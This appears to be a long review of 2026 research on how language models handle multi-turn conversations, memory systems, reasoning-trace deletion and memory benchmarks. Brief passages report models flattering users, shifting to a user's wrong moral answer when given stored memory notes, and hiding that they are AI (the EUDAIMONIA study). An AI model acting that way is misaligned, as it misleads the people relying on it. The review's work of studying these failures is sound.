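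Each model took part in 30 dialogues under two conditions. In one it received the full history, including its own earlier answers. In the other it received the current message and an oracle state summary, which here was the program's correct record of the budget or stock so far.

| Model | Full history, turns 1–5 | Full history, turns 6–20 | Full history, turns 21–100 | State summary, turns 21–100 |
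|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.71 |

Harder questions do not explain the drop in accuracy. In the dialogues where the questions stayed easy, accuracy after turn 20 was still only 0.10 to 0.14 with the full history, compared with 0.82 to 0.86 with the summary.

However, only the questions stay equally difficult. By turn 60, a model with the full history may have to work through sixty turns of deliveries, transfers and corrections, or reuse a total from one of its earlier replies. The summary removes the need for this work, along with the replies themselves, and shortens the final prompt from tens of thousands of tokens to a few hundred. Şenol did not run these dialogues with the user's messages alone, so they do not show how much of the collapse comes from the model's own mistakes.

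The models are also small or old. Şenol could not include Gemma 4 31B, a newer open model, because even the hardest questions were too easy for it during calibration. Current frontier models might fail much later or not at all. With weaker models, an application that tracks stock or money should still keep the figures in a database and send the current values with each request.

The failing replies showed little sign of being wrong. By the last 20 turns, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy had fallen to 0.08, but two answers sampled from the same history still agreed 64% of the time. The wording of repeated replies became slightly more similar than at the start. A user who asked again to check an answer would often have got the same wrong number.

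### When a conversation needs the earlier replies

In both of Şenol's experiments, the user supplies every fact, so the right answer never depends on anything the model said. But in a real conversation that Huang and colleagues examined, the user asks for citations and references, and later writes "The second one is not working." The model cannot know which reference the user means without its earlier reply.

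In another conversation, a user asks for a storage system design, then answers the model's questions with details such as how much data they add each year and which hardware they already own. A model can write a new design from the user's messages alone. Dropping the old reply may even help, because the model is less likely to repeat a design that ignored these details.

Huang and colleagues tested how much this matters on average by replacing each past reply in their 350 real conversations with a short placeholder. Answer quality fell modestly. By their lenient criterion, only one of the four models gave answers comparable in quality to those it gave with the full history, and two stayed on topic about as well. When a one-sentence summary replaced each reply instead, quality was comparable for three models, and all four stayed on topic. The summaries often led to better answers than the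 full replies did, partly because the models repeated themselves less and their typical answer was about 25% shorter.

This main test used a replayed history, in which the past replies came from the chatbots users had originally talked to. When Huang and colleagues gave each model its own replies instead, leaving out those replies often made no clear difference. They also found that leaving out the replies partly restored accuracy on the sharded mathematics problems, which agrees with Şenol's result.

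Researchers use the term "context pollution" for the harm that keeping a model's earlier replies can do to later ones. In their main example, a user gets code for UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later asks for code for a different method, t-SNE. Because the model can still see its old reply, it copies a UMAP setting into the new code and introduces a bug. A judge model found some form of pollution in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2, or 14.3%.

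To test whether any long text would have the same effect, the researchers took the 96 cases in the three most common categories and replaced the old replies with unrelated text of the same length. The judge no longer found pollution in any of them. This rules out length as the cause, but the result is partly built in, because a model can't carry over a bug or a false fact that is no longer in its input. The test also doesn't measure whether the new answers were better overall. (In one case, GPT-5.2 apologised for the filler as if it had written it.)

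An earlier reply is worth keeping if it contains something the user has accepted or may refer to, such as a list, a draft or a choice between options. Guesses about missing details are better removed once the user supplies the facts. Telling the two apart automatically is harder. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to decide at each turn whether GPT-5.2 should see its past replies. It preserved over 99% of the performance but still used 87% of the tokens.

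### Deleting only the reasoning

A reasoning model writes out steps, called a trace, before it answers or acts. Applications do not always send this trace back to the model on later turns. *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's servers remove traces from old turns, while OpenAI recommends keeping them. An intermediary that passes requests between companies may delete all traces.

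Li and colleagues measured the effect on eight open models in tool-calling tasks of two to eight turns. They deleted the traces from all earlier turns but kept the model's actions, the results and the current turn's trace. A program checked whether each session ended correctly.

| Model | Success with old traces | Success without them | Cost of deletion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8% | 0.5% | 51.3 |
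| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2% | 2.7% | 16.5 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1% | 27.8% | 1.3 |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 15.3% | 15.3% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 40.5% | −0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.4% | 34.9% | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.4% | 37.4% | −3.1 |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9% | 4.9% | −3.9 |

For six of the eight models, deleting their own earlier replies made little difference or helped slightly. Baichuan-M2-32B almost stopped working without them, although two other models of the same size were unaffected. R1-Distill-14B improved, but the gain is hardly useful because the model failed at least 95% of the sessions either way.

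A model can also do much more work without its success rate falling. Qwen3-8B completed one task both with and without its old traces, but it needed six tool calls with them and 410 without them. When the researchers deleted only the traces from the first 40% of turns, R1-Distill-14B repeated an identical call in two thirds of its sessions, and in one of those sessions it listed the same directory 418 times.

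Li and colleagues suggest that old traces keep a model on track more than they store facts. They base this on Qwen3-32B, which succeeded on 53% to 56.5% of a smaller set of tasks no matter how many of its traces they deleted. But Qwen3-32B did not need its traces on these tasks, so its results can't show what another model uses them for. The evidence is stronger that the same model can get very different multi-turn scores depending on whether the application sends the traces back.

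### Training a model to match its own single-turn answers

If a model can solve a problem from one message, developers can use its answer to train it for conversation. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters this way, using school mathematics problems that were split across several messages and were not in the test.

In the first of two training stages, the model learns from example conversations in which the assistant waits or asks for missing details until the user has given everything, and then answers. The final answers are mostly the model's own correct solutions to the single-message version of the task. GPT-4o-mini wrote the earlier replies, which contain no part of the solution.

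In the second stage, the original model reads all the pieces in one message and writes an answer. The model in training goes through the same problem over several turns, writing its own intermediate replies. For each token of the answer, both models then assign probabilities to every possible next token, and training reduces the difference between them:

L = (1/n) × Σₜ JS(pₜ, qₜ),

where n is the number of tokens in the answer, pₜ and qₜ are the two sets of probabilities at token t, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when they are identical. Both models have the same facts at this point and differ only in how they received them.

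The table gives accuracy in per cent on 103 test problems. The last column is the gain from training as a share of the original multi-turn gap.

| Model | One message, before training | Several turns, before | Several turns, after | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2 | 39.2 | 60.4 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 44.7 | 71.7 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0 | 58.9 | 78.7 | 76% |
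| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2 | 54.4 | 77.1 | 82% |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4 | 61.2 | 82.4 | 75% |

This lowered the smallest model's score on single messages from 60.2% to 52.6%. The other four models lost at most 4.4 points.

Learning to wait accounted for only part of the improvement. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 44.7% to 55.6% after the first stage and to 71.7% after the second. When the second stage used prewritten intermediate replies instead of the model's own, accuracy reached only 60.0%, so practice with its own replies seems to matter.

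Before training, the models answered too early in some conversations and never answered in 5% to 22% of them, even after the user had revealed everything. Training cut the share with no answer to between 0.9% and 3.3%. Mistral-7B also failed to answer in some conversations in Şenol's test.

Telling the models to wait until they had every value raised accuracy by about 7 points for OLMo 2 and Phi-4 but lowered it for the other three. Waiting also doesn't help when a user gives a complete request with a wrong number and corrects it later, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues point out, because the model should answer the first version and then abandon that answer. Their training method rewards the final reply in a conversation according to how likely the original model would have been to write it after seeing all the correct information at once. In a small test of such corrections, the Llama 3.1 8B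 model from *Found in Conversation* got 69.5% right, compared with 71.0% on the same 20 problems without corrections.

### Whether the gap reflects behaviour or ability

Chen, Wu and Leskovec conclude that the gap is "behavioral rather than capability-bound", meaning that the models already know how to solve the problems but conversation keeps them from using this knowledge. The evidence supports this for school mathematics. The models solve the same problems when given them in one message, and they recover most of their accuracy without learning solutions from a stronger model. In the one case where the researchers tried a stronger teacher, ordinary training on the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B lowered the 3B model's accuracy in conversation from 39.2% to 30.7%.

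But combining facts from several messages and discarding an outdated answer are abilities too. The models were not good enough at them before training, and instructions alone did not reliably get the models to use them. The experiment shows that a small model can learn these skills without becoming better at mathematics.

The trained model may also have learned patterns specific to the test. In both the training and test conversations, the user starts by stating only a goal and supplies every missing fact later. The model can therefore always safely wait for more information, whereas a real user may have nothing to add and want a best guess.

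Chen, Wu and Leskovec found that the skill carried over to SQL and tool calls after brief extra training on each task. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 31.4% to 62.0% on SQL over several turns, close to the 65.4% it originally scored when one message contained all the pieces. The tool-call results are harder to interpret. Phi-4 reached 89.0% over several turns, well above its original single-message score of 67.3%, because the extra training also taught it the checker's strict output format.

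Evidence for larger models and harder requests is more limited. Tack and colleagues briefly trained Qwen3-4B on requests that change, and it still scored well below its single-turn level. A longer run might close more of the gap. Working out which parts of an old request still apply may also be harder to learn than waiting for the last fact.

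## Remembering a fact and acting on it

The question "Which year was higher?" is visibly incomplete, which gives a model a cue to use earlier turns. Other messages look complete but still depend on earlier turns. Suppose a user mentions a peanut allergy while asking about snacks for a flight, and forty messages later writes, "Suggest a noodle dish for dinner." A model that ignores the allergy can give a fluent answer that recommends a dish containing peanuts.

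Four things have to go right for the allergy to affect the answer.

- **Storage:** the application keeps the message about the allergy, or a summary that still mentions it.
- **Finding:** a search of the stored messages returns the allergy, or the application sends the whole history and the model picks the allergy out of it.
- **Validity:** the model recognises whether the allergy still matters. The user may have since learned that the real culprit was shellfish, or the dinner may be for someone else. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) criticises many memory tests for treating a stored fact as useful whenever it is relevant, even though it may be outdated or apply only to certain people.
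- **Use:** the allergy changes which dish the model suggests.

A tester could check the system by asking, "What am I allergic to?" This recall question is easier than the dinner request because it mentions allergies, which makes a search more likely to return the right message, and because the model only has to repeat the fact. The system could therefore answer "peanuts" and still suggest pad thai with crushed peanuts for dinner. The dinner request can also mislead a tester, since a model that no longer has the allergy information might happen to suggest a safe dish.

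EnterpriseMem-Bench mainly tested whether the model could use facts, because its memory conditions gave the model a correct list of the facts it needed. Other tests cover the steps that come before using a fact.

### Notes that leave out half the conversation

Many memory products store short notes about the user in place of the conversation. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested how such notes affect a model's accuracy. For each of 200 moral questions with two possible answers, they simulated a conversation in which the user defended the wrong answer. GPT-5.2 got 94.8% of the questions right with no earlier conversation and 89.7% with the whole conversation in its prompt. When the conversation was replaced with notes from a commercial memory system, it got 78.6% (Zep), 62.3% (MemOS) or 55.7% (Mem0).

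Mem0's notes averaged only 47 tokens and seem to have recorded the user's opinion without the assistant's reply. When the assistant argued against the user, the model still switched from the right answer to the user's wrong one 42.1% of the time, compared with 43.7% when the assistant agreed. The rate fell to 6.9% when the user conceded the point.

How much the notes reduce accuracy depends on the subject. On science and medical questions, they lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by only about 2 points. Bensal and colleagues also found that the wording used to present the notes caused part of the effect, so storage doesn't fully explain it.

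### Stating a rule and following it

*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) tests recall and use separately on the same conversations. Each conversation in its benchmark, StateTrack-Bench, begins with a standing rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points. The user's later messages stay on topic without repeating the rule, and some call for an answer that would break it, such as a request for the pros and cons of each approach.

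The researchers split the conversation into two copies at turn 3, 5, 7, 10 or 12. In one, the user makes another ordinary request, which tests compliance. In the other, the user asks the model to list its current instructions, which tests recall. The recall question never appears in the copy that tests compliance, so it can't remind the model of its instructions there.

Each of seven models took 125 tests, 25 for each of five kinds of rule: numerical limits, formats, personas, facts to remember, and conditional rules. GPT-5.4 judged the replies. To pass, a reply had to follow the rule and answer the request. The researchers then asked the recall question for every failure.

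| Model | Passed, all depths | Passed, turn 3 | Passed, turn 12 | Failures | Failures where the model could state the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100.0% | 100% | 100% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 98.4% | 96% | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.0% | 92% | 96% | 5 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 95.2% | 92% | 96% | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.4% | 100% | 96% | 7 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.4% | 92% | 88% | 12 | 10 |
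| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.4% | 64% | 54% | 47 | 43 |

The models could state the rule in 70 of the 79 failures, so a recall test would have missed most of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounts for more than half of the failures, but the other models could also state the rule in 27 of their 32 failures. The average pass rate stayed between 90% and 92% at every depth up to turn 12. In a pilot with 40 longer conversations, GPT-5.4 passed 92.5% at turn 20 and 82.5% at turn 50.

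However, a reply could fail in this table even if it followed the rule. Zhu and Yuan scored the rule and the request separately for another 70 replies. Thirty failed the combined standard, but 17 of those followed the rule and fell short only on the request. In the 13 cases where the model broke the rule, it could state the rule in only three. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely stated the rule in this check, and in one example Claude followed the rule but refused to say what it was. The check is small, but it makes the figure of 70 out of 79 seem much less reliable.

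The benchmark also has no single-message version, so it can't show how much of the failure comes from the conversation. In a further test at turn 50, six models stated numerical rules correctly every time but followed them only 79.2% of the time. In all five failures, the model had to count something in its own reply, which models can also get wrong in a single message. Repeating the rule after a failure fully fixed only 53.2% of Gemini's cases, so distance from the rule can't be the only problem.

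Some of the published numbers conflict. GPT-5.4 mini's overall pass rate is 98.4%, but its scores on the five kinds of rule average 89%. GPT-5.4 was both the judge and one of the models tested, which is probably a smaller concern because two other judges agreed with it on more than 90% of a sample of 200 replies.

Zhu and Yuan also tested what happens when the user changes or withdraws a rule. The models wrongly followed the old rule in only one of 35 conversations. When the researchers added a reminder that still contained the old rule, the models followed it in 26 of 35. With an updated reminder, they never did. In Tack and colleagues' experiment, the summaries that helped GPT-5.5 after task switches were always correct, but an application that doesn't update its notes can make a model worse at dropping old rules, which it already does well without reminders.

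### How much history to keep

An application that shortens the conversation history must choose which messages to drop. In *How Much Conversation History Does an AI Agent Need?*, Kim and Koch (2026) compared keeping the full history with two ways of shortening it: keeping all the user's messages plus the last three messages of any kind, and keeping only the most recent messages, up to the same total length as the first method.

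In the test conversations, a user settles the item, place and duration of a booking, and the model must state all three at the end. Each conversation has two versions. In the direct version, the user names the item, such as a shuttle. In the reference version, the user accepts an earlier offer from the assistant by its label, so the item's name appears only in the assistant's message. There are 64 conversations of each kind.

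Keeping the user's messages preserved the necessary information in all 64 direct conversations but in none of the 64 reference conversations. Keeping recent messages preserved it in 20 conversations of each type. Qwen2.5-14B, an older open model, did better with the user's messages than with recent messages in 13 of the 16 groups of direct conversations. With the user's messages, it got only two of the 64 reference conversations right.

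When the researchers put the missing offer back, Qwen got 42 right, compared with three when they added filler of the same length. Even with the offer restored, it still failed about a third of the time. Averaged over both kinds of conversation, keeping the user's messages worked better than keeping recent ones but worse than keeping everything. The other model, Mistral-7B, failed almost every conversation even with the full history, so we can learn little from its results about which messages to keep.

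The result is zero because the researchers placed each offer outside the messages that this policy keeps. It shows what an application can lose, but doesn't measure how often that would happen.

In a second experiment, Kim and Koch used 1,100 questions from BEAM, a benchmark with stored histories in the 100,000-token and 500,000-token ranges. A search ranked passages from the history, and Qwen received between one and 20 of them. Giving Qwen three passages instead of ten used 68% fewer tokens and lowered the average score from 48.9 to 43.4 out of 100.

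With less history, the score fell by 7.3 points on questions that had an answer in the history, but rose by 11.4 points on questions where the right response was to say that the information was missing. However, the judge saw only the scoring criterion and the model's reply, and in one case it gave no credit for "No information available" when the criterion called for that answer. The experiment therefore shows how the scores changed, but not how many answers were correct.

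### When one changed fact makes others wrong

If an assistant learns that the user's allergy is actually to shellfish, it also has to reconsider a shopping list it wrote last week. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces StateChangeBench, which tests whether systems detect such consequences.

In one of its 50 cases, an order is addressed to 12 Elm Street. The order has a courier label with that address, a Thursday delivery estimate based on the label's route, an unsent email telling Lena about the arrival, and a gift note. The user then asks to send the parcel to 88 Oak Avenue. This directly contradicts only the address, but the label is now wrong, the estimate is based on the old route, and the email should not go out. The gift note does not need to change.

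The score rewards a system for marking the right consequences as outdated and penalises it for marking others:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of outdated consequences it catches, FP is the number of items it wrongly marks, and FN is the number it misses. The address itself does not count. The table gives the scores in per cent by how many steps separate the consequence from the changed fact. DeepSeek V4 Flash did the work in every system, with reasoning switched off.

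| System | One step | Two steps | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the prompt | 72.5 | 57.8 | 42.6 |
| Mem0 | 65.1 | 47.2 | 30.8 |
| StateGraph | 82.7 | 79.3 | 75.1 |

The model correctly updated 80.2% of the directly contradicted facts but missed many of the consequences for other facts. Its prompt contained the whole history, so lost messages can't explain these errors. Wang and colleagues designed StateGraph to record which facts depend on which others. For each link, it checks whether the later fact would still hold without the earlier one.

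There are only 10 to 15 cases at each distance, and Wang and colleagues ran no significance tests. They also lost the record of how many runs each score combines. They created their own cases, although the people who wrote them did not see how StateGraph works. More importantly, the paper leaves out the results on whether systems held back actions such as Lena's email, because the records were incomplete. The published scores therefore measure how well the systems recognized outdated facts, and there is no evidence yet on what the systems did about them.

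*Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results on MEME, another benchmark of changing facts, which includes questions where a change to one fact alters another. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 82.3% of these correctly when it received only the relevant evidence, 48.2% when it received the whole history, and 3.7% when it received passages chosen by a search. For this model, the main obstacle was isolating the relevant evidence. GPT-4o-mini answered only 1.8% correctly even with the relevant evidence, so it mostly failed to work out what followed from the change.

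### Tests with very long histories

In the best-known memory benchmarks, a system receives a long record of earlier material and then answers questions about it. A program or a judge model compares each reply with a reference answer. In the table, the description of LoCoMo comes from *LycheeMemory V2* (2026), that of LongMemEval-S (the standard version of LongMemEval) from *MemFit* (2026), and that of MemoryAgentBench from Bao and colleagues. The table also covers Liu, Zhang and colleagues' own test, as they describe it in *MIRAGE* (2026).

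| Test | Earlier material | Questions | Question types | Mainly measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 10 conversations of about 600 turns and 16,000 tokens | 1,540 | Single facts, combined facts, time, general knowledge | Recall |
| LongMemEval-S | About 48 chat sessions and 115,000 tokens for each question | 500 | User's facts, assistant's statements, preferences, several sessions, updates, time | Recall, except preferences |
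| MemoryAgentBench | Material from 14 sources | 2,071 | Retrieval, learning from examples, long-range understanding, conflicting facts | Recall, except learning from examples |
| MIRAGE | One conversation containing six images or charts | 200, at four points | Details of the images, half of them unanswerable | Recall and naming the source |

LoCoMo has another 446 questions that researchers usually leave out. According to *ATANT v1.1* (2026), 444 of these have an empty reference answer, because the system is supposed to decline to answer. The usual LoCoMo score therefore doesn't show whether a system can tell that something never came up. *Harness the Memory* (2026) reports that no type of LoCoMo question tests a fact that later changed, so validity is also largely untested.

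These are some 2026 scores, in per cent. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests a system called SoMem, and *From Memory Access to Evidence Sufficiency* (2026) presents one called BiDE-Mem.

| Source | Model that answers | What it receives | LoCoMo | LongMemEval | MemoryAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | GPT-6 Luna | Whole transcript | 84.2 | – | – |
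| Fu and colleagues | GPT-6 Luna | SoMem | 89.0 | – | – |
| Bao and colleagues | GPT-4.1 mini | Whole transcript | 80.6 | 65.6 | – |
| Bao and colleagues | GPT-4.1 mini | Passages from a plain search | 93.7 | 87.5 | – |
| Bao and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Passages from a plain search | – | – | 53.4 |
| *From Memory Access to Evidence Sufficiency* | Qwen3.8-27B | BiDE-Mem | 86.4 or 89.9 | 84.6 or 88.4 | – |
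| Wang and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Flash | StateGraph | 58.0 | 53.9 | 36.6 |

Scores from different studies are not comparable. Mem0 scored 80.3% on LoCoMo in Fu and colleagues' study, 64.2% with GPT-4.1 mini in Bao and colleagues' table, and 56.7% in Wang and colleagues' study. BiDE-Mem's two scores on each benchmark come from different judge models. On LoCoMo, changing the judge moved the score by 3.5 points, more than SoMem's 2.7-point lead over the next-best system in its own study.

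### Wrong answer keys and lenient judges

In *We audited LoCoMo*, penfieldlabs (2026) found errors in 99 of LoCoMo's 1,540 reference answers (6.4%). One answer is a Ferrari 488 GTB, but the conversation contains only the phrase "this beauty" and an image caption about a red sports car. Another gives the wrong date for "last Saturday", and 24 questions attribute a statement to the wrong speaker.

A system that answered every question correctly should therefore score about 93.6%. The plain search in the table above scored 93.7%, so it must have received credit for some answers that were wrong or that matched errors in the answer key. For the audit, penfieldlabs wrote a deliberately wrong but on-topic answer to each question, and the usual judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted 63% of them. The judge caught about 89% of wrong names and dates but often accepted vague answers. This suggests that a system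 can score well by finding the right conversation, even if it misses the needed detail.

*From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) points out that some questions in LoCoMo and LongMemEval have no factual answer in the conversation, and that others mix recall with planning or inference. A model could answer some of these from general knowledge. The main comparisons by Fu and colleagues and Bao and colleagues don't test models without the conversation history, so they don't measure how many points a model could get this way.

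The histories are also short by current standards. LoCoMo's conversations are about 16,000 tokens long, and penfieldlabs notes that even LongMemEval-S fits in the context windows of most current models, which hold 200,000 to a million tokens. An application can therefore send the model the whole history instead of storing and searching it. This is a serious fault in a test of memory products, but less so in a test of how well models use a conversation. GPT-4.1 mini scored 22 points lower on LongMemEval when given the whole transcript than when given the results of a plain search, so a model may not use a history well even when it fits in the prompt.

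Even when systems do search, finding the right session on LongMemEval is nearly a solved problem. *Leto* (2026) reports that some text from the session containing the answer reached the model for 98% of questions with its own method and 99% with a plain search. (The text may still have lacked the exact detail.)

Evidence is harder to find in MemoryAgentBench. Of the systems that Bao and colleagues tested with GPT-4o-mini, the best one found enough evidence for 45.3% of the questions, according to a judge model. When the evidence was sufficient, accuracy was between 80% and 90%, so most of the lost points came from failures to store or find evidence. Replacing the original text with extracted facts lowered the score of plain search from 48.3% to 28.7%.

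The benchmark's questions about conflicting facts use invented facts that contradict the real world, and the model is supposed to answer from the invented ones. *CMI-Mem* (2026) warns that the answering model may notice the contradiction and rely on what it already knows. A wrong answer then doesn't show that the memory failed.

### Right answers without the right source

MIRAGE tests the same facts at several points in one conversation. Liu and colleagues place six charts and screenshots early on, then add unrelated messages. They ask their 200 questions at about 23,000, 50,000 and 80,000 tokens into the conversation, and again at about 100,000, after the software has replaced older turns with a summary. Each question goes to a fresh copy of the conversation. The model must say whether the question has an answer, name the source and give the answer.

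The table shows how often models gave both the right source and the right answer, for questions that had one.

| Model | 23,000 tokens | 50,000 tokens | 80,000 tokens | After summarising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 83.7% | 82.8% | 84.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.5% | 43.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 72.0% | 61.0% | 41.0% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.8% | 54.0% | 18.0% | 44.0% |

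At 80,000 tokens, Qwen3-VL-8B gave the right answer 47% of the time, but gave both the right answer and the right source only 18% of the time. Liu and colleagues take this 29-point gap as evidence that testing answers alone overestimates how well a model uses its history, but this follows only if the model guessed the answers it didn't source correctly. In their own example, the model correctly gives the username "leelin" without naming a source. It could not have guessed that username, so it must have got it from the conversation.

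Requiring a search before each answer raised the combined scores of three Qwen models by 14 to 21 points at 80,000 tokens, but lowered their scores by 8 to 26 points after the software had summarised the conversation. At 80,000 tokens, the requirement also led Qwen3-VL-30B to claim or give an answer to 96% of unanswerable questions, up from 20%. All seven models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

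### Tests that require action

*Beyond Recall* (2026) describes LoCoMo as a test of literal recall, and most of LongMemEval and MIRAGE also test literal recall. Tests of whether a model acts on a remembered fact are more like the dinner request. In *Mem2ActBench* (2026), the user gives an incomplete instruction, and the model has to fill in the details of a software command from earlier conversations. The benchmark has 400 such tasks, and the user never asks directly for the remembered fact.

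In a pilot for *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents failed to act on a correct fact in their prompt 45% to 53% of the time, depending on the memory system. Most models broke a rule far less often in StateTrack-Bench, perhaps because its published prompt tells them to apply the rule to every reply, an instruction that a user who mentions an allergy once doesn't give.

A test of whether a model acts on remembered facts also has to check whether it uses outdated ones. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) first scored replies by whether they contained the required information, then subtracted credit for using outdated information. Scores fell sharply for every system, and the ranking changed because systems that recalled equally well differed in how often they relied on outdated facts.

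LongMemEval's preference questions are most like the dinner request, since the user asks for advice and a good answer has to reflect something they said earlier. According to Bao and colleagues' table, GPT-4.1 mini correctly answered 98.2% of the questions about what the assistant had said, but only 16.7% of the preference questions, when its prompt contained the whole transcript. When the prompt instead contained passages found by a plain search, it answered all the preference questions correctly. There are only 30 of them, and differences in the prompts may explain part of the contrast. Still, an average over all 500 questions would hide most of this weakness.

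## How large the reported gaps are across models and tasks

The reported change from single-turn to multi-turn scores ranges from a loss of 86 points to a gain of 69, largely because researchers have compared different things. The table below covers the main studies, including six introduced here. *Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Myung, 2026) placed everyday requests inside longer chats. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues, 2025) asked science questions after long stretches of other conversation. *THREADMED-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) used real follow-up questions from online threads between patients and doctors. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counted how often models flattered users, hid that they were AI or broke other rules of conduct.

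The last two studies let a model try again after feedback on its code. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated developer to give the feedback, while *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks* (Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues) used a model that could see a correct solution.

| Study | What it compares | Newest models | Difference | Matched tasks? |
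|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tummalapenta and Addanki | Dependent database questions with and without the history | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 | 74 to 86 points lost without it | Same questions, unequal information |
| Laban and Hayashi | One message or several turns | Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 | 24 points lost on average | Yes |
| *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* | One message or several turns | GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5 | 14 to 22 points lost | Yes |
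| Tack and colleagues | A task alone or after changes to the request | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 to 18 points lost on three benchmarks | Same final request, extra information |
| Şenol | Conversations with and without the model's own replies | Llama 4 Scout | 10 to 29 points lost with them | Yes, but both versions are multi-turn |
| Graf and colleagues | A question after related ones or alone | GPT-5.2 | Answers in conversation win 34% to 53% of the time | Yes |
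| Myung | A request in a longer chat or alone | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12 to 41 points lost on average | Same kind of request |
| Hankache and colleagues | A science question after other conversation or alone | GPT-4o | Up to 35 points lost | Yes |
| Munnangi and Savage | A patient's first and third questions | GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 to 25 points lost | No |
| Huang, Zhu and colleagues | Conduct in opening replies and later ones | GPT-6-Astra, Grok-4.7 | 5 to 6 points more violations for the best two models | No |
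| Wu and colleagues | Bugs fixed within one turn and within eight | GPT-6-Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 | 39 to 69 points gained | Same bugs, extra information |
| Rontogiannis and colleagues | Programs before and after hints | o4-mini | From 29 points lost to 8 gained | Same tasks, extra information |

*DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models support people in crisis, reports an average score of 0.742 on 299 single-turn tasks and 0.685 on 419 multi-turn tasks, but the two sets are not matched. The researchers say they can't attribute the gap to the extra turns, because the multi-turn tasks may be harder or graded more strictly. They also tried to measure decline turn by turn, but gave up because clinicians' grades for individual turns agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

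A change in grading alone can shift a score by as much as most of the gaps in the table. In a small pilot for *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026), the same passage scored 22 to 24 points higher when it was graded as the opening turn of a conversation, with the conversation checklist, than when it was graded with the single-turn checklist.

### Points lost and share lost

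Suppose one model falls from 90% to 65% in conversation and another falls from 40% to 25%. If S is the single-turn score and M the multi-turn score, then

- points lost = S − M
- share lost = (S − M) / S.

The first model's score falls from 90% to 65%, and the second's falls from 40% to 25%. The first looks less robust in percentage points, since it loses 25 and the second loses 15. But the second loses a larger share of its original score, 37.5% compared with 28%. The first looks less robust again by error rate, because its errors increase 3.5-fold, from 10% to 35%, while the second's increase by a quarter, from 60% to 75%.

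A weak model can look robust when drops are measured in points, because its score has less room to fall. When Myung tested whether models kept to a length limit, GPT-4o fell from 96% to 63% and Ministral 8B, a small open model, fell from 27% to 11%. GPT-4o lost about twice as many points, but Ministral, which could not have lost more than 27, lost 59% of its score compared with GPT-4o's 34%.

The drop in percentage points is more useful for estimating how many more requests will fail, while the share of the score lost is more useful for estimating how much of a model's single-turn ability survives. On multiple-choice tests, it helps to calculate that share using only the part of the score above guessing. The formula is then (S − M) / (S − g), where S is the single-turn score, M is the multi-turn score and g is the score that guessing would give. In one of Hankache and colleagues' four-option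 tests, GPT-4o fell from 52.4% to 45.8%, losing 13% of its score but 24% of the part above the 25% that guessing would give.

### Ordinary requests in longer chats

Myung used three tasks: answering in at most five sentences, choosing the right one of six tools (such as weather or stock prices), and extracting the date, time and party size from a restaurant booking. GPT-5 wrote about 100 dialogues for each version of each task. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first on the single message and then in conversation.

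| Model | Five-sentence limit | Tool choice | Booking details |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96 → 63 | 100 → 99 | 100 → 86 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93 → 24 | 100 → 93 | 96 → 84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 → 89 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 89 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92 → 33 | 100 → 98 | 92 → 79 |
| Qwen3-4B | 84 → 32 | 100 → 58 | 97 → 83 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83 → 27 | 100 → 89 | 98 → 88 |
| Qwen3-32B | 92 → 54 | 100 → 47 | 100 → 89 |
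| Ministral 8B | 27 → 11 | 99 → 37 | 100 → 88 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 58 → 20 | 100 → 71 | 100 → 89 |

Models had the most trouble with the length limit. In the conversations, the user sets the limit at the start, chats about other things, and then asks for something that invites a long answer, such as the entire rise and fall of the Byzantine Empire.

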